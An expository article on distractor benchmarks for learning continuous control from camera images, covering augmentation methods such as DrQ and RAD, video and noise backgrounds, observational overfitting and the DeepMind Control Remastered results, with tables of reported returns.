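# Distractor benchmarks for visual continuous control: video backgrounds, colours and camera changes

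## Learning control from camera images, and what counts as a distraction

Distractor benchmarks are tests from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. They use visual continuous control tasks, in which the agent sees only camera images and steers a simulated body, such as a walking robot, by setting the forces at its joints many times a second. A distractor benchmark changes how a task looks without changing how it works. For example, a video plays behind the robot, the robot turns from yellow to green, or the camera shifts to one side. A person would still recognise the task, but many agents that had mastered the original fail at the altered version.

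Grigsby and Qi (2020), in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, point out that exact measurements of a robot's state can be expensive or impossible to get outside a simulator, which makes cameras the practical choice. But small differences in lighting, camera position or surroundings can change the pixel values drastically while the robot's state stays the same, so a controller that depends on how one room looks is not much use in another.

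### One task: Walker Walk

Most of these benchmarks build on *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a collection of simulated tasks. The tasks run on MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and touch. Researchers still use the suite, which supplies 39 of the 103 test tasks in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), though that paper's agents receive measurements instead of images.

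The Walker Walk task illustrates the basic terms. The walker is a flat, two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. Its state consists of 18 numbers, which are positions and velocities. An action is six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. At every time step the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 that combines terms for an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return (the sum of rewards over the episode) lies between 0 and 1,000. A return in the 900s means the walker was upright and moving at the required speed for nearly the whole episode. On many other tasks the highest achievable return is well below 1,000, because the body needs time to reach a position that earns full reward. Tassa and colleagues also vary the starting position between episodes so that an agent cannot memorise one sequence of movements.

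By default, the suite gives the agent 24 measurements computed from the state. The image version replaces these with an 84 by 84 pixel colour picture, always from the same camera. One picture shows where the legs are but not how fast they are swinging, so researchers usually stack three consecutive frames into a single observation.

Agents in this literature usually hold each action for several simulator steps. This setting, called action repeat, is commonly 2 for Walker Walk and 8 for the cart-and-pole task Cartpole Swingup. Environment steps count every simulator step, including those where an action is repeated, so with an action repeat of 2, a budget of 500,000 environment steps is 500 episodes and 250,000 decisions.

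Algorithms could learn Walker Walk from pixels from the start, but it took a lot of data. Tassa and colleagues trained an algorithm called D4PG for 100 million steps, and it scored 968 from images and 983 from state measurements. On Humanoid Walk, which has a far more complicated body, it scored 2.6 from images and 931 from state measurements. For the next two years, the field worked on getting results like the Walker Walk one with a small fraction of the data.

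### How an agent learns from pixels

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, set out the algorithm under most of the agents tested on distractor benchmarks, SAC for short. It trains two kinds of neural network side by side. The actor takes an observation and produces a probability distribution over actions. The critic takes an observation and an action and estimates how much reward will follow. The agent stores each step of experience as a record of observation o, action a, reward r and next observation o′, and training goes back over random batches of old records, so that each piece of experience serves many times. For each record the critic's estimate Q(o, a) moves towards the target

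r + γ [ Q(o′, a′) − α log π(a′ | o′) ]

a′ is an action that the actor would take at the next observation, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and the Q inside the brackets comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic. The term with the logarithm is a bonus for unpredictability, and α sets its weight. The actor shifts towards actions to which the critic assigns high values, with the same bonus. The aim, as Haarnoja and colleagues put it, is to "succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible", and the randomness keeps the agent exploring.

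To work from images, SAC needs an encoder, a convolutional network that compresses the stacked frames into a short list of numbers. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) uses an encoder with four convolutional layers and a final dense layer, which reduce the frames to 50 numbers that stand in for the state. The encoder is trained only on the critic's prediction error, so it has to learn which pixels belong to a leg without any labels. Errors in predicted reward provide little information for training a network of this size.

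In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) showed that SAC learns poorly from camera images without aids such as image augmentation. They tested it on three tasks with five encoder designs from earlier work, ranging from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Agents with larger encoders performed worse, which they attributed to overfitting to limited experience. On Walker Walk, performance was mediocre at best with all five encoders.

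Their remedy was to shift the images at random. Each time the algorithm draws a stored image, it pads the edges by four pixels and cuts out a random 84 by 84 window, which moves the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. With these shifts, all five encoders performed about equally well. The reasoning is that a small shift does not change the value of any action, and so does not change which action is best. In symbols, Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a), where f is the shift and ν its size. One stored image thus yields many training examples with the same right answer. The full method, DrQ, also averages the critic's targets and estimates over two shifted copies each, to make them less noisy.

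Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, developed much the same method at the same time and called it RAD. They rendered frames at 100 by 100 pixels and cropped them at random to 84 by 84. *CURL* (2020) had also cropped frames this way, using the same crop for every frame in a stack so that the shifts would not look like motion. A crop both hides the border of the picture and moves its contents. When Laskin and colleagues tested these effects separately, moving the contents gave nearly all of the benefit. Maps of the encoder's activity are consistent with this. Without augmentation the activity concentrated on the walker's forward knee, but with random crops it spread along the edges of the whole body.

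The scores for Walker Walk after 500,000 environment steps give the size of the effect:

| Results from | SAC, images | with RAD | with DrQ | SAC, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laskin and colleagues | 42 | 918 | – | 948 |
| Kostrikov and colleagues | – | – | 921 | 964 |
| Stone and colleagues | 228 | 762 | 711 | – |

In the two original papers, pixel agents scored within about 45 points of agents that receive the state. Stone and colleagues reran them with the published settings and got scores 150 to 200 points lower, with standard errors above 170 over five runs. With that much spread, a 100-point gap between papers on this task means little. The general finding still held up, and *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) described such augmentation as an essential part of several recent algorithms for learning from images.

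### The same task under a different picture

All these scores come from testing the agent in the same scenery it trained in. Laskin and colleagues noted that the Control Suite cannot be used to study generalization because it evaluates an agent on its training environment, so they used a set of video games with unseen levels for that. According to Stone and colleagues, the scenery always has the same kind of camera view, lighting and background, and every change in the image comes from a change in a variable that matters for the task. An encoder trained on these images therefore never has to ignore irrelevant changes.

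A distraction breaks that link. The formal definition starts from a control problem with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T that gives the next state, a reward function R, and a function φ that turns the current state into an image. Grigsby and Qi keep S, A, T and R and replace the default φ₀ with some other φₖ. The walker's weight, its joints and the speed it has to reach stay the same, and only the image changes. With a video background, the image also depends on which frame of the video is playing. It can then be written as φ(s, d), where the frame d changes regardless of what the agent does and affects neither T nor R.

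Under this definition, as long as the new image still contains the state, the best achievable return is unchanged, so any drop in an agent's return comes from perception. This condition matters mostly for camera changes, because a camera that moves until one leg hides the other makes the task harder for any agent. Grigsby and Qi therefore inspected large numbers of sample scenes and chose camera and lighting limits that avoided hiding important information. Even some of the original tasks may not fully meet the condition. Tassa and colleagues suspected that a few of their failures from pixels, for instance on the swimming tasks, came from camera views that could not show both the target and the details of the body.

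Distractions can look just like domain randomization, a technique for moving controllers from simulation to real robots. In domain randomization, the designer trains the agent in many simulated worlds with random textures, lights and so on, hoping that the real world will look like one more variant. The designer can generate as much variation as training needs and switch it off afterwards. By contrast, the agent cannot influence distractions or request more of them, and they are still there at test time. Stone and colleagues describe them as part of the problem rather than part of the solution. The same video of a street could serve either purpose. A method that trains on random backgrounds it generates is therefore using domain randomization (or data augmentation, its close relative) to cope with a distractor benchmark, and if its backgrounds resemble the benchmark's, its score partly reflects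 that resemblance.

Distractions also differ in timing. A static distraction, such as a background photograph or a new body colour, stays fixed throughout an episode and can change only when a new episode begins. A dynamic distraction, such as a playing video or a drifting camera, changes from frame to frame. One reason to expect dynamic distractions to be harder is that the agent infers speed from differences between stacked frames. A still background drops out of those differences, while a moving one adds motion unrelated to the walker. However, an agent sees many more variants per episode when the distractions are dynamic, and Stone and colleagues suggest that this is why their agents scored higher when trained with dynamic distractions.

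### Three ways to run the test

The same distraction can support quite different experiments, depending on when the agent first meets it.

In a zero-shot test, the agent trains in the clean environment and then faces distractions with no further learning. In DeepMind Control Remastered, Grigsby and Qi's zero-shot benchmark, agents train under one appearance and are tested under a hundred others with new textures, colours, lights and cameras. The test measures how much a finished policy depends on the look of its training scene. It reveals little about whether the algorithm could have learned to ignore the distraction, because a single unchanging scene gives the agent no evidence about which features may vary. A low score is therefore partly a result of the protocol. The agent needs some prior assumption about what may vary, and in practice this usually comes from the choice of augmentation.

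A researcher can instead train and test the agent with the same distractions. This measures whether the agent can learn the task when much of each image is irrelevant, which is a fair model of a robot that trains in the busy room where it will later work. It cannot show that the agent generalizes, because with one background video, or even four, the encoder may get used to those clips. Stone and colleagues found that scores on the training videos fell as the number of videos rose, which fits this explanation, though a larger set is also harder to learn from.

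In the remaining protocol, agents train on some distractions and are tested on others. In the Distracting Control Suite, they train on up to 60 videos and are tested on 30 new ones. If the score holds, the agent has learned to ignore backgrounds in general, or at least backgrounds of that type. If it trained only with video distractions, the result doesn't show whether it can handle a moving camera. A low score could mean that the agent failed to transfer what it learned or that it never learned the task with distractions present, so the score on the training distractions is needed to tell which.

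### Measuring the loss

For the zero-shot case Grigsby and Qi report a generalization error, which expresses the loss as a share of the training return:

E_G = (training return − mean test return) / training return

A hypothetical agent that earns a return of 900 in the clean environment and averages 450 over a set of altered ones has a generalization error of (900 − 450) / 900, or 50%. Dividing by the training return puts strong and weak agents on one scale, but an agent that drops from 200 to 100 also gets 50%, though it could barely walk to begin with. An agent that ignores its camera and repeats one fixed sequence of movements scores close to 0%, since no change of scenery can affect it, even if its returns are low throughout. The percentage is therefore useful only alongside the two returns used to calculate it. The average of 450 also doesn't show whether the agent did moderately worse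 under every altered appearance or walked perfectly under half of them and failed under the rest.

### Observational overfitting

A change of background can affect an agent that has learned to walk. The usual explanation, given in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), is that the agent overfits observationally, meaning it relies on image features that correlate with reward in training but are irrelevant to the task.

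Their example is the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, in which the agent earns reward for moving to the right. They highlighted the pixels that most affected the agent's choices and found that these included the timer in the corner of the screen, clouds and background textures. The timer advances as the level goes on, so it is a useful clue to progress in levels the agent has already played. An agent shown only the scoreboard area still reached the full training reward. When they covered that area with a black rectangle during training, the mean score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where runs typically differed by about 40. The improvement was real but modest, so the timer was only part of the problem.

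A simple algebraic example from the same paper shows why training does not correct the fault. Suppose the observation consists of two transformed copies of the state s: W·s, whose transformation is the same in every level, and V·s, whose transformation changes with the level. An agent training in one level can take a share α of its information from the first copy and 1 − α from the second. Its actions in that level are the same whatever α is, so every α earns the same training reward, but only α = 1 still works when the level changes. For a simplified one-step problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent does not remove the dependence on the second copy. In their simulations, the resulting gap grew roughly as the square root of the size of the irrelevant part of the observation.

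The walker images also contain a second copy of the walking speed. The camera travels with the walker, so the floor pattern slides past as it moves, and an encoder could read the speed from the floor as well as from the legs. An encoder that relied on the floor would lose that reading if the floor changed. Like the Sonic timer, the floor was not designed as a clue.

Song and colleagues use the term strictly, requiring the irrelevant feature to track the agent's progress, and they contrast this with earlier tests whose changing backgrounds did so loosely or not at all. Grigsby and Qi use it more broadly and attribute any loss under a purely visual change to overfitting on irrelevant features. But an encoder trained only on images with a plain blue backdrop may also produce arbitrary outputs when a street scene appears, even if it never used the backdrop. Both faults lower the return, so the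 return alone cannot distinguish them. Telling them apart requires changing one feature at a time, as with the black rectangle over the timer.

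## Natural video behind MuJoCo agents, and the test with pure noise

In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) argued that the field's standard test environments were too simple. They noted that the source code of some Atari games takes up less than 100 kilobytes and the core of the MuJoCo physics engine about one megabyte, while a standard stereo camera on a robot produces over ten megabytes every second. Agents that master such simple environments are often brittle outside them.

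They proposed feeding recordings of the real world into the simulators, because they expected real footage to give the tasks more meaningful structure than random noise, which would also complicate the image. Footage comes in separate clips, so a researcher can train an agent on some and test it on others. At the time, most agents were trained and tested in the same simulator. Anyone with a computer and an internet connection can also repeat these experiments, unlike experiments on robots.

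### Driving videos in place of the floor

They applied the idea to four MuJoCo tasks from OpenAI's Gym collection: Ant (a four-legged body), Swimmer (a chain of links moving through fluid), Hopper (a single leg) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner). Returns on these tasks are not capped at 1,000 and can reach several thousand. Instead of the usual joint positions and velocities, the agent received stacks of four greyscale images, each 84 by 84 pixels, from a camera that followed the body.

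They replaced the floor in each picture with footage of people driving cars, taken from Kinetics, a large collection of short clips of human actions. The frames played in their original order, so the background moved as in a real recording. In Atari games, they put video wherever the screen was black.

The agents trained and tested on the same 840 driving videos, so a good score with these videos is not evidence of generalization. The authors aimed to separate training from testing, and did so in their other new tasks, which were built from photographs. Later work often uses different videos for training and testing. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), for example, draws four background videos for training and four different ones for evaluation.

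### Equal scores with no picture at all

The algorithms tested included PPO and A2C, which, unlike SAC, learn only from fresh experience. On the four MuJoCo tasks, scores with video backgrounds stayed close to those with the plain background, with small gaps mostly on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

Zhang, Wu and Pineau suspected that the agents were ignoring the camera. They replaced the whole image with Gaussian noise, random pixel values that contain no information about the body, and trained the agents again. PPO and A2C learned policies as good as those learned from real images. The researchers concluded that the policies were open-loop, meaning that the actions did not depend on the observations. They called MuJoCo "an odd choice for an RL benchmark" and reported results on the four tasks but left them out of their proposed benchmark. They also recommended pure noise as a general test for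 open-loop policies.

In the 16 Atari games, by contrast, the videos often lowered scores sharply, and in some games the agents failed completely. Four of the games were also tested with Gaussian noise as the background, with the game's own objects left visible. Scores were best with the plain background and worst with video, while scores with noise were in between or close to those with the plain background. In Amidar, noise barely affected PPO, but video cost it most of its score. Driving videos can therefore be a hard test, provided the agent has to look at the screen to do well.

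### How far the open-loop inference goes

The noise experiment shows that an agent given noise instead of images can reach the same score as an agent with a camera. The agent with the camera may still have used its images, because two quite different policies can earn the same return. A more direct test would take the agent trained on images and replace its camera input with noise. If its score held, it had been ignoring the camera.

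The network listed for these tasks has no memory, and the noise carries no information about time. The noise agent therefore drew its action from the same distribution at every step, and could not even follow a fixed schedule, such as left leg then right leg, as an ordinary open-loop controller can. If it kept up with the agents that could see, the most likely explanation is that none of them had learned to run very well. The result may therefore reflect the weakness of PPO and A2C at learning from pixels as much as it reflects the tasks.

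Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, measured how far a proper open-loop controller gets on the same four bodies. They gave each joint i a target angle that follows a sine wave:

q_i(t) = a_i · sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i

Here a_i is the size of the swing, b_i its centre and φ_i its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ_i advances at one speed while the leg swings and at another while it pushes. A search procedure tuned these numbers, about a dozen, using only the total return of each episode. The comparison algorithms received joint measurements instead of images and trained for one million steps.

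| Task | SAC | PPO | Open-loop sine waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 |

(The PPO figure for Hopper is identical to the one Raffin and colleagues give for a fifth task, Walker2d, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

The sine waves do about as well as PPO, which makes the 2018 finding less surprising. But SAC scores more than three times as much on every task except Swimmer. Swimmer seems to need no feedback at this level of performance, while on the other three tasks a policy that ignores the body's state misses most of the available reward. Even the sine waves rely on some feedback, because a low-level controller compares each joint's real angle with its target to set the force. Raffin and colleagues count that controller as part of the environment.

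They also added noise to a single sensor, and the return of a normally trained SAC agent fell quickly. When they trained SAC with noise on that sensor from the start, it learned to ignore the sensor and still performed well. The first agent had therefore come to depend on an input the task did not need.

### Can the later pixel agents be open-loop?

The 2018 inference concerned two algorithms on four tasks, so it doesn't automatically extend to the SAC-based agents of the DeepMind Control Suite. For agents that learn in the clean environment, the evidence is against it. Stone and colleagues found that their best agents lost half their score when a video made up less than a tenth of the background blend and the original backdrop made up the rest. A change of background cannot lower the return of an open-loop policy, so those agents were using their images.

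That alone doesn't prove that the tasks require sight. As with the noisy sensor, an agent might depend on an input it could do without. The effect of random crops is better evidence. In the clean environment, Stone and colleagues' SAC agents averaged 265 over six tasks without crops and 836 with them. Crops only help an agent interpret images, so if a blind policy could earn 836, the agents without crops should have had a fair chance of finding it too. The suite's varied starting positions also make it less likely that a blind policy would work.

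The concern is more serious for agents that train with distractions present. An agent that cannot pick out the body against a moving background may learn to act without using the image, and its return can still be above zero. Suppose an agent scores 200 with videos playing, and an agent that trains on noise scores 180 on the same task. The first agent has learned almost nothing from its camera, although 200 looks like partial success. The score on noise is therefore the baseline for judging the score with videos. The noise control also helps to explain a score that does not fall under distraction, by distinguishing an agent that learned to filter out the background from one that never used the image. The Distracting Control Suite includes a similar control, in which the camera faces backwards.

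### The videos move to DeepMind Control

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) made this setting widely used. Its method, DBC, adds a training objective to SAC that encourages the encoder to produce similar outputs for two images when they lead to similar rewards and futures, however different they look. The researchers tested DBC on nine DeepMind Control tasks, each with the default background, with coloured circles that moved like ideal gas particles and passed through one another, and with natural video from Kinetics. The distractions were present during training.

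With the default background, SLAC, which learns by reconstructing its images, generally did best. With the circles, DBC's returns stayed about the same while those of the other methods started to fall. With video, DBC did substantially better than all the others. These results are learning curves averaged over ten runs, with no table of final scores for the control tasks.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues also trained agents with the circles and tested them on video. They took the result as evidence that DBC learns to ignore the background whatever it contains. A blind agent would pass that test too, but they also examined the encoder by averaging ten images it had placed close together. The robot came out sharp and the backgrounds blurred, which means the encoder had grouped the images by the robot's pose.

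Later studies kept the setting but cast doubt on whether DBC's distance objective explained its success. In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) built a plain version of SAC that predicts the next reward and the next encoded state, without the distance objective. It scored higher than DBC on average over six tasks, although they took DBC's results from its publication instead of rerunning it. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared five methods of DBC's type with simpler baselines on 14 pixel tasks. Unmodified SAC was a strong baseline, and the distance objective alone helped only marginally.

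Luo and colleagues also found that greyscale video added little difficulty, while Gaussian noise in the background remained hard. This is roughly the reverse of the Atari result, where video reduced scores more than noise did. It also counts against the idea that video had little effect here because the agents learned open-loop policies, which ignore the image. Such policies would score the same with either background, so the agents could have learned them with noise too.

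The driving videos nevertheless became a convention. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) used greyscale clips from the Kinetics "driving car" class to compare its results with DBC's, and *AD3* (2024) used them too. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) took its backgrounds from the same class. *INFOrmation Prioritization* and *AD3* also placed a recording of a similar robot behind the controlled one, so the agent has to work out which of the two moving bodies responds to its actions.

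### Contrastive World Models

Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, published in September, still uses the three versions from the 2020 paper but shows the Kinetics videos in full colour, which Li thinks may be harder. Li starts from Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a world model (a network that predicts how the scene evolves) and trains its policy on the model's predictions. Dreamer learns its internal state by reconstructing the camera image. When a video plays in the background, much of the image is irrelevant to the task, so the model uses much of its capacity to reconstruct the traffic in the video.

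Li removes the reconstruction and sets the model a recognition problem. Given its current state and the next few actions, written together as c, the model has to pick out a patch of the image that really followed from among patches of other images in the training batch. Training pushes up the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the patches:

exp(cᵀ W e(o_future)) / Σ_b exp(cᵀ W e(o_b))

Here e is the encoded patch, W is a learned matrix, and the sum runs over the images in the batch. The model does not have to reconstruct the traffic in the background video.

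Li tested three tasks, Finger Spin, Cheetah Run and Walker Walk, with three runs each of one million environment steps. The rivals were Dreamer and a variant that predicts the encoding of a future image without contrasting it with others. The outcomes are again learning curves, without a table of scores:

| Background | Dreamer | Prediction without contrast | Li's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | comparable | comparable | comparable |
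| Moving balls | well behind on Cheetah Run | stays near its starting level on all three tasks | matches or beats Dreamer on two tasks |
| Colour video | little progress | near random | clearly best on all three tasks |

Li claims in the abstract that the method has a substantial lead over both rivals when distractors are present. With the moving balls, the detailed results support that claim against Dreamer on at most two of the three tasks. The results with video support it much more clearly, but they conflict with earlier evidence. In the 2020 paper, a contrastive method did poorly with video, and the authors explained why this should be expected. A contrastive objective rewards the encoder for keeping anything that helps to predict the future image, and a continuing video is partly predictable, so a model could recognise the right future image by the traffic in the video. Li's explanation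 for the better result is that distractors do not consistently help to predict individual patches, whereas the body does. Three runs on three tasks can't settle which explanation is right. Li also did not compare the method with an agent trained on pure noise, which would show how much of each return depends on seeing the body.

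## DeepMind Control Remastered: new textures, colours, lights and cameras

The video tests of 2018 and 2020 altered each image after the simulator had rendered it, usually by pasting footage over pixels of the background's colour. For DeepMind Control Remastered, Grigsby and Qi changed the scene before rendering, giving the simulator new floors, backdrops and colours. This also let them move the light and the camera. Pasting footage over the background cannot reproduce those changes, because a new viewpoint alters how every object looks.

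### One number for each appearance

The program generates each scene's appearance pseudo-randomly from a number called the visual seed. It picks a floor from more than 300 textures, such as rock, grass, ice and concrete, and a backdrop from more than 100 landscape photographs. Floors and backdrops alone give over 30,000 combinations. The program also picks a body colour from the full colour range and a separate colour for any target, and it sets the position and angle of the camera and the position and quality of the light. The same seed always produces the same scene for a given task, so two laboratories can test their agents on identical pictures.

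The Control Suite already had a random seed for the robot's starting position. Grigsby and Qi renamed it the dynamics seed and kept it separate from the visual seed, so a researcher can repeat the same movements in front of new scenery, or the reverse. Visual seed 0 gives the default look, although in some tasks they moved the default camera to show more of the floor or background.

The initial release covers 24 tasks in 10 domains. A domain is one body with its surroundings. Tasks in the same domain share their scenes, so seed 11 looks the same in both Fish tasks (Swim and Upright). Fish, Humanoid and Reacher have no background setting, in some cases because the camera looks straight down. Camera changes are limited to small shifts and tilts, and Grigsby and Qi kept several ranges narrower than they could have so that the benchmark would suit the methods of the time.

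All these distractions are static, so neither the floor nor the landscape changes during an episode.

### Agents can learn inside a remastered scene

If agents could not learn to walk on the new floors at all, a poor test score would reveal little about generalization. Grigsby and Qi therefore trained agents from scratch in the default version of Walker Walk and in three remastered ones, with each agent staying in a single scene. They compared three ways of helping SAC learn from images:

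- SAC+AE also trains the encoder to keep enough information for a second network to reconstruct the image.
- CURL also trains the encoder to match two random crops of the same frames.
- SAC+AUG, called SAC with crops below, shifts the images at random as DrQ does. It also adds a small penalty, λ‖e(o) − e(z(o))‖², where e is the encoder and z the augmentation. The penalty grows as the encoder's outputs for the original and the altered image move apart.

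SAC+AE and CURL did well in all four scenes. SAC with crops collapsed early in training in one scene, and the original DrQ code showed a similar effect. On another task, Ball in Cup Catch, Grigsby and Qi compared the default scene with more than 60 remastered ones and found the new scenes only slightly harder.

The complicated pictures therefore do not prevent learning, and the large losses in the next experiment must come mainly from the change of scene. This result does not show that the agents could learn in many scenes at once. Grigsby and Qi tested that with eight parallel copies of the environment, each with a different visual seed. They saw positive results only on the simplest domains and dropped the experiment because of its cost. They give no scores for it, so it is unclear whether the agents failed to learn in the eight scenes or failed to transfer what they learned to new ones.

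### What happens in a hundred new scenes

In the main experiment, Grigsby and Qi trained agents only in the default scene, then tested each one from 100 starting positions in that scene and in 100 remastered scenes with three starting positions each. Walker Walk agents trained for 500,000 environment steps, the usual number for this task. The table gives the return in the default scene, then in the new scenes, averaged over five training runs. The last column gives the generalization error of SAC with crops, which is the share of its training return that it lost in the new scenes.

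| Task | SAC+AE | CURL | SAC with crops | Error, SAC with crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 643.6 → 25.0 | 622.7 → 25.3 | 919.3 → 28.0 | 97.0% |
| Cheetah Run | 387.9 → 4.2 | 202.3 → 2.4 | 712.8 → 19.8 | 97.2% |
| Hopper Stand | 631.8 → 1.6 | 425.5 → 1.9 | 878.1 → 3.3 | 99.6% |
| Finger Spin | 622.1 → 0.1 | 731.3 → 1.6 | 916.7 → 7.4 | 99.2% |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 647.0 → 99.2 | 815.6 → 106.3 | 934.5 → 103.0 | 89.0% |
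| Cartpole Balance | 942.8 → 212.3 | 885.7 → 233.3 | 987.4 → 218.8 | 77.8% |

On Walker Walk, the three methods' scores differ by almost 300 points in the default scene but by only three in the new ones. Since the average score in the new scenes is 28, at most about 3% of the episodes can have gone as well as in training. The walker may still have walked in a few scenes, but it lost almost all of its performance in nearly all of them.

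The smaller errors on the last two tasks probably don't mean that those agents generalize better. In Cartpole Balance the pole starts close to upright, so even a useless controller collects reward until the pole falls. All three methods score between 212 and 233 there, which looks more like the return of a useless controller than that of a partly preserved skill. The results include no score for an agent acting at random, or for one trained on pure noise as in the 2018 experiments, either of which would have shown whether this is right.

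The percentages are also a poor way to rank the methods. On Walker Walk, CURL has a lower error than SAC with crops (95.9% against 97.0%) but also a lower return in the new scenes.

### One factor at a time

Each kind of change can be turned on separately, so Grigsby and Qi could test the same agents with only the light altered, or only the floor. These are the returns on Walker Walk. The last column adds colour jitter, an augmentation that randomly changes the colours of the training images.

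| What changes | SAC+AE | CURL | SAC with crops | SAC with crops and colour jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default scene) | 643.6 | 622.7 | 919.3 | 925.1 |
| Light | 538.0 | 472.8 | 830.1 | 905.4 |
| Camera | 145.9 | 532.6 | 518.3 | 459.6 |
| Body colour | 316.9 | 231.7 | 550.7 | 852.6 |
| Floor | 31.7 | 25.8 | 31.1 | 535.3 |
| Background | 53.8 | 46.3 | 106.2 | 240.3 |
| Everything | 25.0 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 71.9 |

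SAC with crops lost about 10% of its return under new lighting, 40% with a new body colour, 44% with a moved camera, 88% with a new backdrop and 97% with a new floor. Changing the floor alone reduced the return as much as changing everything together.

One possible reason is observational overfitting, with the encoder extracting walking speed from the floor pattern. Results on the other tasks partly support this. The return of SAC with crops dropped more with new floors than with new backdrops on only two of the six tasks, Walker Walk and Cheetah Run, the two tasks in which the body has to travel. On Cheetah Run it fell from 712.7 to 127.9 with new floors and to 310.6 with new backdrops. The pattern is weaker for the other methods. SAC+AE and CURL also dropped more with new floors on Finger Spin, where nothing travels. How much of the picture the floor fills may also matter.

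The effect of moving the camera depends heavily on the method. On Walker Walk, SAC+AE's score fell from 644 to 146, while CURL's fell from 623 to 533. SAC+AE is the only one of the three methods that trains without random crops, and Grigsby and Qi suggest that a crop works much like a slight camera shift. Even with random crops, SAC's score on Hopper Stand fell from 878.1 to 195.2 when the camera moved.

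They also conclude that all methods adapt well to changes in lighting. That holds for most of the tasks, but on Cheetah Run, SAC with crops lost 55% of its return when only the lighting changed.

Any ranking of the factors also depends on how much each one varies. Body colours cover the whole colour range and the floors include hundreds of textures, while the camera moves only slightly. If the camera moved more, it could easily rank first.

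### What colour jitter and network randomization recover

Random crops teach an agent that position in the picture may shift a little, but stronger augmentations are needed to show it a walker in another colour. Colour jitter randomly changes properties such as brightness and hue. Network randomization, also called random convolution, passes the image through a small convolutional layer with random weights, which changes colours and fine texture but leaves shapes mostly recognisable. Grigsby and Qi apply the same random choice to every frame in a stack and to the current and next observation, so the changes do not look like events in the scene.

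On Walker Walk, colour jitter raised the return with new body colours from 550.7 to 852.6 and made lighting changes almost harmless. Its effect on the other factors varied by task. The next table shows returns for SAC with crops, before and after adding colour jitter.

| Task | New floor | New background | All factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup Catch | 147.1 → 949.3 | 118.6 → 509.4 | 103.0 → 322.1 |
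| Finger Spin | 470.3 → 795.7 | 98.1 → 274.6 | 7.4 → 82.8 |
| Cartpole Balance | 565.1 → 978.3 | 422.2 → 457.1 | 218.8 → 358.6 |
| Walker Walk | 31.1 → 535.3 | 106.2 → 240.3 | 28.0 → 71.9 |
| Cheetah Run | 127.9 → 144.3 | 310.6 → 359.7 | 19.8 → 47.4 |
| Hopper Stand | 46.0 → 144.5 | 39.5 → 50.5 | 3.3 → 1.8 |

Grigsby and Qi write that these agents can ignore changes in floor texture. This is true in the top three rows, where returns almost equal those in the default scene. It is at best partly true in the other three, where the cheetah gained only 16 points and the hopper's return fell from 848 in the default scene to 145.

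The tasks divide into those where the body stands or runs on the floor (walker, cheetah and hopper) and those where it does not (ball and cup, finger and cart). Colour jitter recolours the default checkerboard but keeps the edges of its tiles, so an agent could rely on those edges during training and lose them when the floor texture changes to sand. That would explain the division, but Grigsby and Qi did not test it.

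On most tasks, colour jitter recovered less of the lost return with new backgrounds than with new floors. This is probably because the default backdrop is plain, and recolouring a plain surface cannot produce the ridges and trees of a landscape photograph. Jitter changes the colours in an image but not where things are, and it did not help at all with moved cameras. On Walker Walk, the return was 459.6 with jitter and 518.3 without it.

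Network randomization did somewhat better than jitter on the three tasks for which Grigsby and Qi report it. With every factor changed at once, it scored 411.2 on Ball in Cup Catch, 154.7 on Finger Spin and 377.4 on Cartpole Balance. Even the best of these results, on Ball in Cup Catch, was a loss of 57%.

Strong augmentation can also lower scores in the original scene. On Finger Spin, both methods scored about 798, against 916.7 with crops alone. Grigsby and Qi attribute this drop to regularization and describe the augmentations as a kind of domain randomization that the agent generates for itself. On that reading, the recovery on body colour and lighting is unsurprising, because the training images contained altered colours. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws a similar conclusion from a different benchmark, where crops alone leave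 a large generalization gap that follow-up methods needed random convolution or random overlay to close.

### Two diagnostics of the encoder

Grigsby and Qi used two diagnostics to find where in the agent the failure occurs, which the tables of lost reward don't show. Both concern the encoder, the network that turns the image into 50 numbers.

For the first test they froze the robot in one state s and rendered it with hundreds of different floors. Each rendering went through the trained encoder, and for each output number j they computed the standard deviation across the floors:

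σ_j = standard deviation over k of e_j(φ_k(s))

Here φ_k(s) is the picture of state s with floor k. Since the robot has not moved, an encoder that generalized perfectly would produce the same 50 numbers for every floor, and every σ_j would be zero. On Ball in Cup Catch, the encoder trained with network randomization had a much smaller spread than the one trained with crops alone. Colour jitter gave very similar results on Cartpole Balance.

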